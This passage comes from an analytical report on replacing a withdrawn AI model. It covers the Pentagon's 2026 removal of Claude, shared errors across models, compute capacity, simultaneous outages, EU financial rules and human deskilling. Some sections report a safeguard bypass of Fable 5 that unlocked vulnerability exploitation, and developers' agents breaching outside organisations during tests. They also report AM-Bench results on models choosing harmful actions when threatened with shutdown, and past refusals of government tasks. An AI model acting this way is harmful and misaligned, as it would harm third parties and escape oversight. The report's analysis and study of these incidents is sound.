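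Such a layer makes the technical change quick but does not settle whether the company may use the replacement. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check a substitute model against their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any industry regulations before sending work to it. A company can switch the same day if it has done those checks beforehand, but otherwise it may have to wait even if the substitute works.

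## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026: rivals on hand, seven months to switch

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had no vetted substitute ready when it decided to stop using Claude in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI all had capable models to sell, but Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The switch took just over seven months.

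### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

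The department replied that both categories contained many grey areas and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company. It said that the military's own standards and procedures determine how to use a tool once the military has bought it, as Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported.

On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he "had many other vendors to choose from", but also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats imply opposite views of how easily the department could replace Claude. Before the talks broke down, a senior official had conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind"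 in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage.

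The Pentagon removed Claude because it objected to the supplier, not because the model had developed a fault. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The removal therefore cannot show whether substitutes decide if a dangerous product is withdrawn.

The case shows how long switching can take even for a customer in a strong position. The department wanted to stop using Claude, could order its staff to do so, and had three other suppliers to choose from. But few companies have to certify software for classified networks, so the seven months don't predict how long others would take.

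### From the order to the last use

Trump allowed "a Six Month phase out period for Agencies like the Department of War", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Hegseth barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, effective immediately, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The most dependent user got the most time, as the claim about form predicts. Anthropic told a court that it was contradictory to require up to six more months of Claude for the military while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

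The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement, and the military used Claude in that war. OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but that did not give the military a working replacement. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

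Claude was still in use when the six months ran out in late August. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Two lawsuits ran alongside the phase-out, because the department had designated Anthropic under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and again on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, but said the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

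The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation and on 8 April declined to suspend it, unwilling to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier's limits on its product can be a supply-chain risk even without hostile intent, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability, as the model's trainer, to influence Claude through updates, and on past cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

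The ban on Claude in defence work therefore stayed in force throughout. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

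### Rebuilding, recertifying and retraining

The software company Palantir operates Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to search satellite images and drone footage and then feed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. The difficulty was that Maven relied on prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Reuters, in a March report carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so engineers have to test each prompt again.

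Switching also required recertification, since any replacement has to pass a security review before it can run on a classified network. One contractor told Reuters this could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said it could take 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on a classified network "takes months and months and months".

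The whole removal took about seven months, so Saunders's range was too long for at least the most important systems. The department probably hurried its reviewers, so recertification time depends partly on official priorities, as the supply of CPAP machines did. A faster review may also be less thorough.

Retraining is harder to measure. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines, expected slightly more of it early in the transition, because staff would be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She thought the heaviest users would lose the most. An IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

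Developers also lost their agents, versions of the model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Reuters reported that some had built agents to sift through very large amounts of data and could not move them to another supplier. Kahn had described Claude on the classified networks as closer to a chatbot than an agent, so these developers may have been working on other systems.

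### Staff who waited for a settlement

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" orders to stop using Claude because they were still building workflows with it. A chief information officer at another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly.

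Delay can be sensible even for someone with no particular liking for Claude. Suppose that moving a team costs K days of work, and that there is a probability p that the ban will end before the deadline. A team that moves at once pays K for certain, while a team that waits pays K only if the ban stands. Waiting saves, on average,

p × K days.

In an invented example with K = 20 and an even chance of a settlement, that is 10 days, so the team should wait unless it considers the penalty for delay greater than that. A phase-out that leaves the old product running until the last day therefore gives people a reason to put off the move, and every favourable court ruling or friendly meeting gives them another. Switching also takes more work if they keep building on the old product in the meantime.

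People and companies with more to lose from delay moved sooner. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Capital Brief reported that some defence technology companies were replacing Claude within days of the announcement. Harstrick, who spoke for a group of them, said most had large defence contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly.

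Outside the Pentagon, waiting turned out to be the better choice, because a civilian agency that hurried to remove Claude in March could have paid to switch away and then back. After the spring rulings, other agencies could keep using Claude, and defence contractors could use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported. On 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on usage, according to Business Today.

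### What replaced Claude

The department signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the BBC's sources said some military departments were using OpenAI's tools more widely than before. Some tasks at first had no AI replacement. An official told Reuters in March that staff were searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Staff can fall back on manual work only while they still have the skills to do it.

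Opinions of the new models differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, the IT contractor who spoke to Reuters had called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had reason to defend the decision, and the contractor was only one critic of it. The models had also changed in the six months between their remarks, so both could have been right.

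Another official, quoted in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Putting Claude on the same platform would not have removed those limits.

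By the department's standard, OpenAI may not be a complete substitute either. OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are close to the two limits the department refused to accept from Anthropic. The contracts may define them more narrowly, or give the department more say over what they cover. The similarity is also consistent with Judge Lin's finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. In a November interview with CNBC, Michael gave a broader reason, that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the undisputed facts in the California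 case include only two remaining restrictions.

### Two accounts of the final months

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the move was about 90% complete, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the department would finish by the end of the month. He said the transition had "been great".

Several people familiar with the matter, however, told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They described it as a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. The sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI.

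The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Michael did not say what the 90% measured, and the remaining 10% could have included heavily used systems that were hard to move. The BBC's sources said Claude had been part of Maven, but the report is unclear on whether it was still there in September. If it was, Michael was wrong about the most important system. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Michael was defending his policy and some contractors may have preferred Claude.

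The missed deadline is better evidence than either account, because the department set it itself. Kahn told the BBC that the time taken showed such systems "are not just plug and play". Some of the delay came from staff holding out for a settlement, so the technical work needed less than seven months.

### Equivalent models that are not interchangeable

On 27 February several rivals could do much of what Claude did, so the substitute's value A in the decision rule was high. But the coverage s on the classified networks was close to zero, because the department had not yet approved and connected any of the rivals. General test results are a poor guide to how soon an organisation can use a rival model if it has spent two years building prompts, agents and habits around the original. Fable 5's users, by contrast, had had only three days to build anything around it.

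The government ordered the removal on the eve of a war, despite a shortage of ready replacements and a warning from one of its officials that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult. The shortage affected how long the removal took and which users got extra time.

In September, Michael acknowledged the Pentagon's own mistake, saying that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried that the model might fall behind its competitors, but relying on one model also makes it hard to leave a supplier for any reason. His remedy was to bring in several models.

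As Belo found, a second supplier cannot fully replace the first until the work built on the first has moved across. The department had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in unclassified settings before the dispute, but they could not replace Claude on the networks where only it was approved. Michael said that each new model had different strengths "depending on the mission". If staff on each mission settle on a favourite, the department will have several suppliers but still depend on a single model for each job.

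## When rival models share a fault or lack capacity

The Pentagon had capable rivals to Claude, but none was ready on its classified networks. A rival that is ready can still fail as a substitute if it has the fault that prompted the suspension, or if its developer lacks the computers to serve everyone who needs it. Both problems have occurred with medical products. Celebrex carried some of the same heart risk as Bextra, and ResMed could not build enough machines to replace Philips's.

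### What other models could also do

While Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done after Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's report included one exploit, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on it could reproduce it.

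If that is right, the suspension did little to keep this ability from anyone who wanted to misuse it. Such a person needs only one model that will do the job, and is likely to search harder for it than an ordinary customer would for a replacement. When the harm comes from misuse, substitutes may therefore serve a larger share of would-be misusers than of other users.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its tests covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If a bypass ever unlocked that full ability in Fable 5, rivals would not share the fault.

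Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. On the first, a bypass scores low if weaker models can already do the same thing. That is sensible for judging a single model, but if several developers release models with the same dangerous ability, each can point to the others, and none of them scores high. FDA's device guidance avoids this by having the agency consider whether a risk is common to the whole industry, and FDA put its boxed warning on every prescription NSAID at once.

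In the summer of 2026, several developers reported a more serious kind of shared fault. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their agents had entered outside systems during tests.

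If a regulator had suspended one of these developers' models for such conduct, many customers would have moved to a developer with a similar incident on its record. The suspension would have made them safer only if the new model did this less often or its developer contained it better. We can't tell from the disclosures, because they report that something happened at each company but not how often. A developer that examines its logs closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. Some of the fault lay in how the companies had set up the tests, and customers' own systems may not have the same flaws. When a fault is this widespread, restricting one ability in every model, such as unsupervised internet access, may do more good than withdrawing one model.

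### Evidence that models differ in conduct

Some models misbehave more than others. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five providers on 35 simulated office jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare, 25 times each. While doing routine tasks, the model came across a threat to itself or its goals, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to respond harmfully. Another AI model, GPT-5 mini, judged the results.

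The rates of harmful choices differed by up to 62 percentage points between models. Two Gemini models had the highest rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate near zero in every kind of scenario. A customer leaving a high-rate model could therefore have switched to a much better one, at least by this measure.

But a model's behaviour in these office scenarios may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. One Anthropic model did best in them, yet other Anthropic models breached outside organisations in different situations. A model that behaves well when someone threatens to replace it may still overstep when it is trying to complete a hacking exercise. A regulator would have to test the proposed substitute for the conduct that caused the suspension.

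Safeguards differ too, even between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would unlock only low-risk tasks. A failure in such a filter can be limited to one developer's models. A rival's model can then serve as a substitute, and the developer can also repair the filter and bring its model back, as Anthropic did.

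### Do models make the same mistakes?

A model might also be suspended because it gives wrong answers, for example about medicines or the law. Its users would then need a rival that does not give the same wrong answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Wrong answers matched somewhat more often between models from the same company, and more often between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

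This last result complicates the search for a substitute, because the rivals most able to replace a leading model's benefits are other leading models, which are also the most likely to share its mistakes.

Random choice is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They ran 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each, and looked at all 703 pairs. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and from that how often the two would give the same wrong answer by chance. They then calculated

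κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree as much as possible.

Tieman and Markou also measured how alike two models' writing was, by checking how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. The average κ was 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Shared mistakes were therefore more common than chance predicts, but by much less than the 60% figure suggests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because κ here also counts cases in which only one model was wrong. Pairs varied widely. On a set of hard science questions, one pair gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of the cases where at least one model was wrong, and another did so in 2.1%. The choice of substitute therefore matters,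 and a customer could test for shared mistakes beforehand.

Results on specialised knowledge are more worrying. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user could not tell which one.

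Rival models also appear to make very similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean they always erred together. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Models that all forecast 50% therefore have identical errors, even if they reached that answer independently. The models tested are also old by now.

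Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what this means for a group that uses several models. They gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between a share's price and its true value did not explain. If that part has variance σ² in each model and average correlation ρ between models, then the variance of the average over N models is

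σ² × (1 − ρ) / N + σ² × ρ

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 with one model and a minimum of 0.010 however many were used, so adding models could remove only about half of it. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. When the researchers gave every trader in a simulated market the same misleading commentary, prices strayed five to seven times further from true value than in a market with no AI traders. These results come from a simulation, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields behave the same way.

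Evidence from programming is mixed on how far AI models share faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined code from twelve models for 224 problems and found that the programs frequently failed on the same inputs. Combining different models helped more than using one model repeatedly, but only to a limited extent. However, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that failures were less correlated among AI-written programs than among human-written ones. Some correlation is normal when several authors attempt the same hard problem, so shared mistakes alone do not distinguish AI models from human programmers.

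Researchers also dispute the claim that models give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known study that had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to one question will look alike. They found that some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and that simply changing the prompt made answers more varied. They did not settle whether the effect is real.

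Most of this research covers exam questions, forecasts and code, not conduct such as breaking into a computer system. It suggests that switching to a rival will remove some of a suspended model's mistakes and keep others.

### Not enough computers

Even a rival that doesn't share the fault needs spare computing capacity to take on more users. In a hypothetical example, a provider with 40% of all AI usage is suspended. Its rivals handle the other 60% and could each take on 15% more than they do now. Together they could absorb 0.15 × 60 = 9 of the missing 40 percentage points, or less than a quarter.

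In general, if the suspended provider has a share m of usage and its rivals can expand by a fraction c, the coverage s is at most

c × (1 − m) / m

| Suspended provider's share of usage | Room at rivals (15% spare) | Displaced usage covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 points | All of it |
| 20% | 12 points | 60% |
| 40% | 9 points | 22.5% |

*Invented figures.*

If rivals have spare capacity equal to 15% of their current usage, they can fully replace a provider with up to about 13% of total usage. To replace one with 40%, they would need 67% spare capacity. A larger provider is harder to replace because it leaves more users to serve and less rival capacity to serve them. With only 15% spare, rivals could cover 22.5% of the larger provider's usage. In the earlier invented example, withdrawal was worthwhile only if coverage exceeded 75%, so coverage this low would leave users far worse off.

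The example assumes that the suspended provider's computers stand idle. That may be true if a government bars the whole company, at least until other firms can rent the computers and install their own models. If only one model is suspended, the developer can run an older one on the same computers, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. Breathing machines lacked this advantage, because ResMed could not use Philips's factories. Suspending a single model may therefore cause no shortage, but a severe one could follow if a large company is suspended.

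AI companies do not appear to publish how much spare capacity they hold, so the 15% is a guess. A few indirect signs suggest that it is small. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let most subscribers use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week it charged them extra for any use. These terms are consistent with a shortage of computers, but they could also be ordinary pricing.

Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store days after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. On 2 March 2026, Claude's website and app failed around the world, though outside companies could still reach it through its API. New users may have overloaded the service, but the report does not establish the cause.

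### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services had problems at the same time. Notebookcheck took the times from the companies' status logs. Anthropic recorded errors in Claude Sonnet 5 from 12:37 to 12:56 UTC, and then in a group of larger models from 13:26 to 16:16. OpenAI recorded errors in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex from 14:58 to 16:55. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, xAI reported that Grok began failing at 13:30.

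So ChatGPT and Claude both had problems during the same 78 minutes. A service notice from Duke University's IT office, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), lists problems with both that morning. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, pointed out that switching models does little for a business when several services fail at once.

Older models were not a safe fallback either. Anthropic's first notice, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), listed Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The full list in Notebookcheck's account also includes Opus 4.8, which had stood in for Fable 5 in June. An older model can replace a faulty newer one, but not if both depend on the same failing equipment.

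Overlaps like this should be rare if services fail independently. If two services were each down for 10 hours in 90 days, at random times, they would both be down for an average of 10 × 10 / 2,160 hours, or about three minutes. One overlap of 78 minutes does not prove a common cause, since it could be a coincidence and services may fail more often during busy working hours. CircleID reported that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incident at the time. Anthropic called its own problem an "infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside supplier.

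Users leaving one failing service might also have overloaded another. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an anonymous blog post, repeats this guess. ChatGPT failed an hour and a half after Claude, so users leaving Claude could have overloaded it, but such a shift could not have started Claude's outage. Proof would require figures on new traffic, and status pages don't report those. OpenAI's status page entry mentions a mitigation and a recovery, but no surge in users.

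Gemini was the one large service without an official incident. Notebookcheck counted about 500 user complaints about it, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 about ChatGPT in the US. Customers who had Gemini ready could probably have switched to it, but a few hours of extra use would not show whether Google could have served the others' customers for weeks.

A shared supplier can bring down an AI service. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage of almost seven hours on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which cut off one region. The provider's automatic defences against attacks then caused a second disruption. Any rival relying on the same equipment could have failed at the same time, and customers can rarely find out which suppliers two AI companies share.

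### How financial regulators test for a replacement

Banks have depended on a few technology suppliers for much longer than on AI models, and financial regulators already ask whether a supplier can be replaced. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets the rules. It has applied since January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and their technology suppliers.

Before a bank signs a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies heavily on that supplier or closely connected ones. Article 28 requires an exit plan for such services, and the Pentagon had no equivalent for Claude. The bank must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to them or bring the work in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. It must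 be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients.

DORA also lets European supervisors designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. One of the criteria in Article 31 is substitutability. Supervisors consider whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, given the number of suppliers, their market shares and the complexity of the technology. They also consider how hard it would be to move data and work elsewhere, including the cost, the time and any new risks. These two considerations correspond roughly to the substitute's value and coverage and to the switching cost K in the decision rule. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

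The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. Its 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned about dependence on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and ready-made models. It also warned that if many firms used the same models and data, their trading, lending and pricing could become more alike, a problem Ross and colleagues later simulated. A follow-up report in 2025 proposed indicators that authorities could monitor, including some for how easily a supplier could be replaced.

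These rules mostly test whether one firm could leave one supplier. They do much less to test whether the alternative has the same fault, or whether it could serve all the customers if they left together. A hundred banks could each have a sound plan for leaving the same AI company, with the same rival as the alternative in every plan. Supervisors could notice this under DORA, which requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must also record how replaceable the supplier is and whether they have identified an alternative. Supervisors could count how often each alternative appears, but they would still have to ask the alternative supplier how many new customers it could take.

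## People as the fallback for a suspended AI system

If rival models share a suspended model's fault, or their developers lack the computers to serve its users, people may have to take the work back, as some Pentagon staff did when they returned to spreadsheets. People can still work when a data centre fails, but they may have lost the skill, there may be too few of them, or the AI system may have been doing work that nobody did before. People may regain lost skills with practice, but a company has to find and train missing staff.

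### Does the skill survive?

Concern about lost skill is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered industrial plants where machines did the routine work and people watched for trouble. She argued that skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Later operators lack the experience that the first ones gained before the plant was automated.

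The best-known test of this idea with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 in a trial that used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when it was off in the three months after. The share of examinations that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, or 60 fewer per 1,000,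 with a confidence interval of 16 to 105. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience.

The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during an examination when the AI was on.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate. But the doctors may have been busier, and the study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial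 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considered this omission important and found it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, so part of it could be chance highs returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. In a reply to letters in the journal, the researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

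*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

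| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, from Pedersen and colleagues.*

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The result is less certain for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

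The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In the decision rule, a temporary loss would be part of the switching cost K, whereas a permanent one would lower A, the value of people as a substitute. Neither study separately measured the first days after AI was removed, which matter most if a regulator suspends a system without notice.

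Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after they began using AI and found no decline in their detection rate when they worked without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues were more cautious, because doctors can learn a lot in three years. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

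Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but unproven. Bainbridge's warning about successors remains untested, because none of the doctors had learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

### How much work can people take back?

People who have kept all their skill may still be unable to do everything the AI system helped them do. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

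In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

If AI multiplies a person's output by g, and the person would work at a fraction k of their old speed without it, losing the AI cuts output by

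1 − k / g

With g = 2.09 and no loss of skill (k = 1), the cut is 52%. If developers had also become 10% slower at unaided work, it would be 57%.

The consequences depend on whether the company used AI to produce more or to employ fewer people.

| Company | Staff | Output with AI | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its staff and produces more | 100 | 209 | 100 |
| Cuts its staff and produces the same | 48 | 100 | 48 |

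*Invented companies, both with an output of 100 from 100 staff before AI.*

Both companies lose 52% of their current output. The first returns to its output before AI, which its customers managed with then. The second falls to less than half its output before AI and has to hire 52 people to recover. The company in the study resembled the first, because its total pull requests roughly tripled.

The 52% probably overstates the loss. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raises output to 1.46 times its level without AI, which implies a loss of 32%. This estimate comes from comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The comparison removes company-wide growth, some of which may also have come from AI, so the true loss could lie between 32% and 52%.

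Pull request counts also measure activity rather than value. He and colleagues found several signs that developers were doing more work and not just splitting it into smaller pieces, but they could not measure what the added code achieved. Developers who could do only half as much would presumably drop the least useful work first. The count also leaves out design, meetings and mentoring. The company bought AI tools without usage limits, and the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

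The count understates the loss in one respect, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. More lines are not necessarily more valuable, but people would have to write the extra lines if the company wanted the same code.

Developers gained more the longer they used AI, according to He and colleagues, who estimate that output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. By the formula above, a suspension would cut output by 34% at three months and 50% at nine. The estimates for later months are less certain, partly because the company was changing in other ways. Still, they help explain why a newly launched model such as Fable 5 is easier to give up.

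### Work that people never did

Some of the work an AI system does is work that people did not do before. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output the most after adopting AI, by about 86%, apparently because it let people who had written little code write more. If the company lost its AI tools, most of these managers would probably go back to managing, and the company would lose extra output that it did not have until recently.

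A new task becomes harder to give up once other things depend on it. Between 2024 and 2026, the same company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. Without AI, its developers would have to maintain about 60% more code than in 2024 while working at their old speed.

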